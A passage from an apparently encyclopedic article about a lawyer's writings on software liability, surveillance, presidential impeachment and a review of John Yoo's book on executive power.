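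In 2024, Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, combined the two methods in *Standards for Software Liability*. He proposed a minimum set of definite rules about the product and a safe harbor that would protect companies with a secure development process from liability. According to Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), the proposal sorts vulnerabilities into easy ones that the vendor should have found, obscure ones that nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and everything in between. Ordinary products liability would govern the middle group.

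Suppose a company passes its yearly audits but sells a router with the same fixed password built into every unit. Under Chong's standard, the audits might be a complete defense. Under Sharma's, the only question would be whether the company could reasonably have designed the router without the fixed password. Dempsey would presumably put the flaw below his floor, so the company would lose however good its procedures were. The product-based rules give the better result here, and Chong's own evidence supports them. If a buffer overflow is entirely preventable, a court hardly needs an audit report to find that one is a defect. The dispute in *Larsen* was also over the design of the car.

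Her standard is fairer when a flaw is obscure. Facebook blamed its 2018 data breach on an unforeseeable interaction of three bugs, and Chong (2020), in *The Challenge of Software Liability*, thought the law should take such claims seriously. But courts can only judge a process if they know which practices work. Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* (2023) reports little evidence linking particular security measures to better outcomes, and warns that companies will supply their own evidence. By 2020 Chong also expected any reasonable law to use known vulnerabilities as a benchmark, which moves her closer to Dempsey. The Just Security article raises a concern about that benchmark too, because a company could satisfy it by choosing obscure components that nobody had examined. Dempsey's combination still handles a wider range of flaws than the rule Chong proposed in 2013. Lipner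 (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, rejects tort liability altogether and would rather make companies' development processes transparent.

### What the series leaves open

Chong did not claim to offer a complete plan, but some of the gaps are large. She calls the economic loss doctrine a bigger problem than license terms, but she never says in Part 5 how a statute should deal with it. She also doesn't decide who would write the security standards or say who is responsible for a flaw in a component that came from somebody else. Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, looks for an answer to the component question in a 1916 ruling by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who held Buick liable for a faulty wheel that another firm had made. But checking a wheel is much easier than checking borrowed code. Just Security describes a simple 1,000-line application that relied on an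 open-source component of more than a million lines.

She warns against "crushing liability" but proposes no limit on damages. Musser (2025) explains in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* why a limit matters. Every customer receives the same code, so one mistake can harm millions of them at once. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed capping a maker's liability at 15 percent of its annual revenue. If that cap applied to each plaintiff separately and 425 large companies sued, the maker could owe almost 64 years' worth of revenue. If all plaintiffs shared one cap, the first to win might leave nothing for the others. Musser suggests letting a maker move the claims into a single class action, where a court would divide a limited fund.

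Chong's focus on vulnerabilities also leaves out accidents. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled computers around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses. No attacker was involved, so a law limited to vulnerabilities would not have covered it. Musser makes this criticism of nearly all recent proposals, and it applies to Chong's too.

### Reception and the law today

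Within days, a post titled *Who's Responsible For Bad Code?* on Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, excerpted Part 1. *The New Republic* headlined Part 4 *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software*, though the duties Chong went on to propose were modest.

The most substantial reply, Rosenzweig's (2013) *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, came the day after Lawfare collected the series. Rosenzweig recast Chong's case in economic terms, arguing that the law should place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He imagined a railroad whose sparks burn hay beside the track. If spark arrestors cost $100,000 and each farmer loses $5,000, the railroad should pay once more than 20 farmers are affected. (Rosenzweig writes 100, which doesn't fit his figures.) He thought Chong had made a strong case that better code would cost less than insecurity, and cited an estimate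 that cybercrime and espionage cost the US economy $100 billion a year. But he called this an open empirical question because nobody had measured the cost of slower innovation.

There is little evidence of the series' later influence. DFRLab cites it as the only one of its 123 texts to discuss code audits or penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Musser cites Chong's 2020 article but not "Bad Code".

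In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation that would limit contractual disclaimers, set a standard of care and create a safe harbor. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reported that officials were still gathering opinions in late 2024 and expected to finish by the end of March 2025. By then Donald Trump was president, and Musser wrote in November 2025 that the new administration had shown no particular interest in the idea and that the law was largely unchanged. The European Union has gone further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Makers are strictly liable for defects, which can include a failure to supply necessary security updates. The directive exempts free and open-source software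 that developers supply outside a commercial activity, as Chong did. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage or the loss of data they don't use professionally, so a business that loses money to a hacked program still has to rely on its contract.

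## Clerkship, editing and legal writing after 2013

After finishing at Yale in 2014, Chong clerked on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, served as deputy managing editor of Lawfare and worked as a lawyer in Washington, D.C. Her Lawfare biography lists the clerkship and the editing post, and her undated author page at Washington Monthly, a political magazine, describes her as a lawyer based in D.C. The dates of these jobs, the judge she clerked for and her employers in legal practice are not in the public record.

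The Third Circuit hears appeals from the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands. A clerk there reads the briefs and the trial record, researches the law and helps a judge prepare for argument and draft opinions. Lawfare's deputy managing editor ranked just below the managing editor. A deputy normally helps commission and edit articles, although Lawfare's biography of Chong does not describe her duties. Jurecic's CV lists the same post from January to April 2018 (Jurecic, 2021), so Chong probably held it at some other time. Chong had left the post by September 2020, when her Washington Monthly byline called her a former deputy managing editor.

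### Cyborgs and surveillance

Chong's first substantial publication after law school was a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Wittes and Chong (2014), in *Our Cyborg Future*, took their starting point from *Riley v. California*, which the Supreme Court had decided that June. The justices ruled unanimously that police need a warrant to search the data on a phone they seize during an arrest. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". (The paper's author note also fills in the Ford Foundation fellowship: Chong had spent a summer at Brookings researching national security.)

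Wittes and Chong took the Martian example seriously, arguing that people who carry smartphones are already becoming cyborgs, part human and part machine, much like people with pacemakers or robotic limbs. Brookings' *We Are All Cyborgs Now* summarizes three features of cyborgs: they generate data whenever they use their devices, collect data in photographs and videos, and combine machine records with biological ones, as health apps do. A search history can even stand in for a person's thoughts.

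This matters most for surveillance, because agencies such as the National Security Agency treat data as separate from the person it describes. If a phone is part of its owner, collecting its data looks more like searching the owner. Wittes told Vice that when people merge with machines, the law must either give rights to the machine or take them away from the person. According to Brookings, he and Chong concluded that sound surveillance policy has to wait until people decide how closely they want to live with technology. That conclusion is unsatisfying, because people make this decision every time they buy a phone, and the surveillance continues in the meantime.

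The metaphor may also be unnecessary. A phone is private because it reveals so much, whether or not it counts as part of the body. Phone companies also hold much of the revealing data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a customer's past location records from a phone company. Roberts repeated his line about anatomy, but he did not have to define the boundary between person and machine.

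### Software liability in 2020

Chong returned to the subject of "Bad Code" on April 6, 2020, in a Lawfare series on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. In 2013 she had complained that software makers had little legal reason to write secure code. She now wrote that liability had already arrived haphazardly, and that Congress had to decide whether to give it a coherent structure.

Her evidence came mainly from settlements. The Federal Trade Commission had used its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices to pursue D-Link, whose routers and cameras allegedly shipped with login credentials written into the code. A July 2019 settlement required D-Link to adopt a full software security program. Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had knowingly sold flawed video surveillance technology to government agencies. The federal government, 15 states and the District of Columbia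 brought that case under laws against defrauding taxpayers.

Chong thought such cases frightened companies without making clear what they should do. From the D-Link settlement, for instance, other manufacturers can learn that fixed passwords are risky, but not how much testing would be enough. She said Congress could either set rules for suits by citizens and state attorneys general or give the job to an agency such as the FTC, but she did not choose between them.

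She was also less certain about open-source software. In 2013 she would have exempted its contributors, but she now listed liability for free and open-source programs among the problems a law would have to work out. She raised other questions that "Bad Code" had left open, including how long a company must support old software and how manufacturers, dealers and retailers should share liability without passing it on to consumers. Under the Solarium Commission's proposal, as Lawfare later described it, liability would fall on the "final goods assembler".

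One of her main examples doesn't fit the subject of software liability very well. Equifax agreed to pay $575 million after a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, but it had not written the faulty program. It used open-source software, received a government warning about a critical flaw in it, and then ran a badly configured scan that missed the flaw, which stayed in place for more than four months. The LinkedIn and Sony cases in "Bad Code" were weak examples for the same reason. Chong has no known later statement on software liability.

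### When can Congress impeach a president?

Most of Chong's known writing from 2017 and 2018 is about President Donald Trump. On May 16, 2017, she wrote a summary for Lawfare of a court argument over his revised travel ban. In June she argued that pushing for his impeachment too early made little practical sense, and in July she argued for the same caution on constitutional grounds.

Under the Constitution, the House can impeach, or charge, a president for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The Senate then tries him and can remove him by a two-thirds vote. In *To Impeach a President*, Chong (2017) explained the grounds for impeachment using a 69-page handbook that the Yale law professor Charles Black published in 1974, during Watergate. Lawfare published the handbook's central chapter online with her essay.

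Black interpreted "high Crimes and Misdemeanors" in light of the words listed before it, treason and bribery. Someone who asks for ice cream, candy "or something else good" would accept cake but not a bicycle pump. High crimes must likewise resemble treason and bribery in being extremely serious, corrupting or subverting the process of government, and being plainly wrong to an honorable person. They need not break any criminal law. Black imagined a president who moved to Saudi Arabia so that he could have four wives and tried to govern by mail, whom Congress could surely remove even though his conduct was legal.

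Black also reasoned that Congress can't impeach a president for something a reasonable person would not have recognized as abusive. He based this limit on the Constitution's bans on retroactive criminal laws and on bills of attainder, which Chong had discussed in her outlawry article.

Chong then applied the test to Trump. She dismissed treason because the United States was not at war with Russia, and she saw no clear exchange that would count as bribery. The firing of FBI director James Comey troubled her more, since Trump had all but admitted that he wanted to curb the bureau's investigation of Russian election interference. She concluded that the facts did not yet support impeachment but arguably supported an inquiry.

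Less than six weeks later, on August 28, she and Wittes called for that inquiry. In the passage that dagblog (2017) reprinted, they conceded that the evidence of crime was "little clearer" than it had been a month before. They relied instead on everything Trump had "done, said, tweeted and indeed been" since his inauguration. This is hard to reconcile with Black's passage, which Chong had quoted in July, saying that a charge should name a definite act and that "general lowness and shabbiness" should not be enough. An inquiry does need less support than an impeachment, because its purpose is to find out whether such an act exists. But a president's whole character gives the House little guidance on what to investigate.

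Wittes and Chong had set aside Trump's business interests on the ground that Congress could deal with conflicts of interest by other means. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, called this reasoning fallacious as applied to the Emoluments Clause, which forbids officeholders to accept payments from foreign governments without the consent of Congress. Chong (2017), in *Impeaching Trump*, replied that Congress had done nothing about Trump's conflicts and was even paying the Justice Department lawyers who defended his right to profit. She thought Congress could not then credibly call the same conduct impeachable.

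Tribe was right, at least about the foreign payments, because the clause requires Congress's consent and silence doesn't count as consent. Chong's rule would also let a friendly Congress protect a president by doing nothing. Her reply is more convincing as a charge of hypocrisy against the members who sat in 2017 than as a limit on what later members could treat as an offense.

In the same article she challenged Gerald Ford's 1970 remark that an impeachable offense is whatever a majority of the House considers it to be. She counted 80 years out of 228 in which the president's opponents had controlled the House, yet the House had impeached only Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton. That suggests restraint, but both men were Democrats facing Republican majorities, so the record hardly shows that party is irrelevant.

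Chong's best argument in these essays came in January 2018, in a reply to the law professor Josh Blackman. Blackman had written that Congress could not impeach Trump for firing Comey, whatever Trump's reasons, because the Constitution gives the president exclusive control over such removals. In *Impeachment-Proof?*, Chong (2018) asked what would happen if Trump sold a pardon for $1 million, or recognized Jerusalem as Israel's capital in return for a suitcase of money. Only the president can pardon people or recognize foreign governments, yet Congress could obviously impeach him for taking the bribe. Blackman might answer that bribery is an exception because the Constitution lists it as a ground for impeachment. But the same sentence lists treason and high crimes, and if those are exceptions too, the president has no immunity left.

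Her position requires Congress to judge a president's motives, but she replied that courts judge motives all the time. Blackman also thought the Constitution ruled out criminal prosecution, and the Supreme Court has since moved toward his view. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it gave former presidents absolute immunity for using their exclusive powers and told courts not to examine motives when separating official acts from private ones. The ruling left Congress's power to impeach intact, so that power now matters more than it did when Chong defended it.

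The House impeached Trump in December 2019 for pressing Ukraine to investigate a political rival and for obstructing the congressional inquiry. The charges didn't rely on any criminal statute, which Black and Chong had said was unnecessary, and they didn't cover his businesses. The Senate acquitted him. By then the constitutional scholar Philip Bobbitt, who wrote new chapters for a 2018 edition of Black's handbook, had cited Chong's essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum.

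### The review of John Yoo's book

Chong wrote about presidential power again in September 2020, when she reviewed John Yoo's *Defender in Chief*, published on July 28. Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, had worked as a lawyer in the George W. Bush administration and was best known for his legal defense of waterboarding. According to the Hoover Institution (2020), he argued that Trump had returned to the founders' vision of presidential power rather than threatened the Constitution.

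Yoo relied heavily on Alexander Hamilton's argument in *Federalist* No. 70 that a single executive would have more "energy" than a committee. Chong answered in *Donald Trump, Constitutional Grift, and John Yoo* (Washington Monthly, 2020) that Hamilton's more important reason for wanting one president was that the public would know whom to blame. She had drawn the same lesson from James Madison and James Wilson in her 2017 essay on impeachment myths. If Hamilton wanted to concentrate power so that people could hold the president accountable, his essay is weak support for letting a president do nearly as he likes.

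She also objected that Yoo kept writing about the president's "rights", when the Constitution gives him only conditional authorities. Trump had likewise claimed an "absolute right" to pardon himself and to close the border. Chong called this language "constitutional grift", but the wording matters less than she suggests. Her list of Yoo's supposed rights includes receiving ambassadors, which everyone agrees the president may do, whether it is called a right or an authority.

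Her factual corrections are harder to dispute. Yoo wrote that senators could not question witnesses or debate the meaning of high crimes at an impeachment trial, but Senate rules let them submit written questions and, if a majority agrees, debate behind closed doors. He also wrote that Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, had definitively cleared Trump, but Mueller's report expressly did not exonerate Trump.

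Yoo had changed his mind as well. In early 2017 he wrote in *The New York Times* that he had "grave concerns" about Trump's use of power, and he criticized the firing of the acting attorney general, Sally Yates. But in the book he wrote that a president may remove subordinates for any reason. Chong complained that he never explained the change. In Reason's *John Yoo*, Gene Healy also noticed the change and recalled that in 2016 Yoo had said Trump reminded him of "early Mussolini".

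Chong also doubted that Trump had strengthened the presidency. Yoo credited him with appointing two conservative justices, which any Republican president would have done. She conceded more on foreign affairs, where Trump had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord on his own authority, but thought this mostly reflected decades of acquiescence by Congress. She considered Trump's air strikes on Syria Yoo's best example of expanded power but his worst example of constitutional conduct, because the legal theory behind them left Congress's power to declare war almost meaningless. In 2017 she had written that the first of those strikes was inconceivable as a ground for impeachment because Congress had been silent about it. The two views are compatible, but together they leave a president free to exceed his powers whenever Congress does not object.

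Her last objection was to advice Yoo was reportedly giving the White House. In June 2020 the Supreme Court had ruled that Trump had not followed the required procedure in ending DACA, a program that protected immigrants who had come to the country as children. Yoo argued that the ruling let presidents start unlawful programs that their successors would need years to undo. Trump soon said that the ruling had given him new powers, and he promised immigration and health care plans without Congress. Chong objected that, on Yoo's theory, Trump would be exploiting a ruling that made it easier to break the law, which conflicted with defending the Constitution.

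Other reviewers were kinder to the book. Reviewing *Defender in Chief* for LegBranch, Louis Fisher praised the research and wrote that Yoo did not support every presidential initiative without qualification. This suggests that Chong overstated her case when she called "presidential carte blanche" more or less the book's premise, but it doesn't support Yoo's account of the Senate rules or the Mueller report. Yoo is not known to have replied to her.
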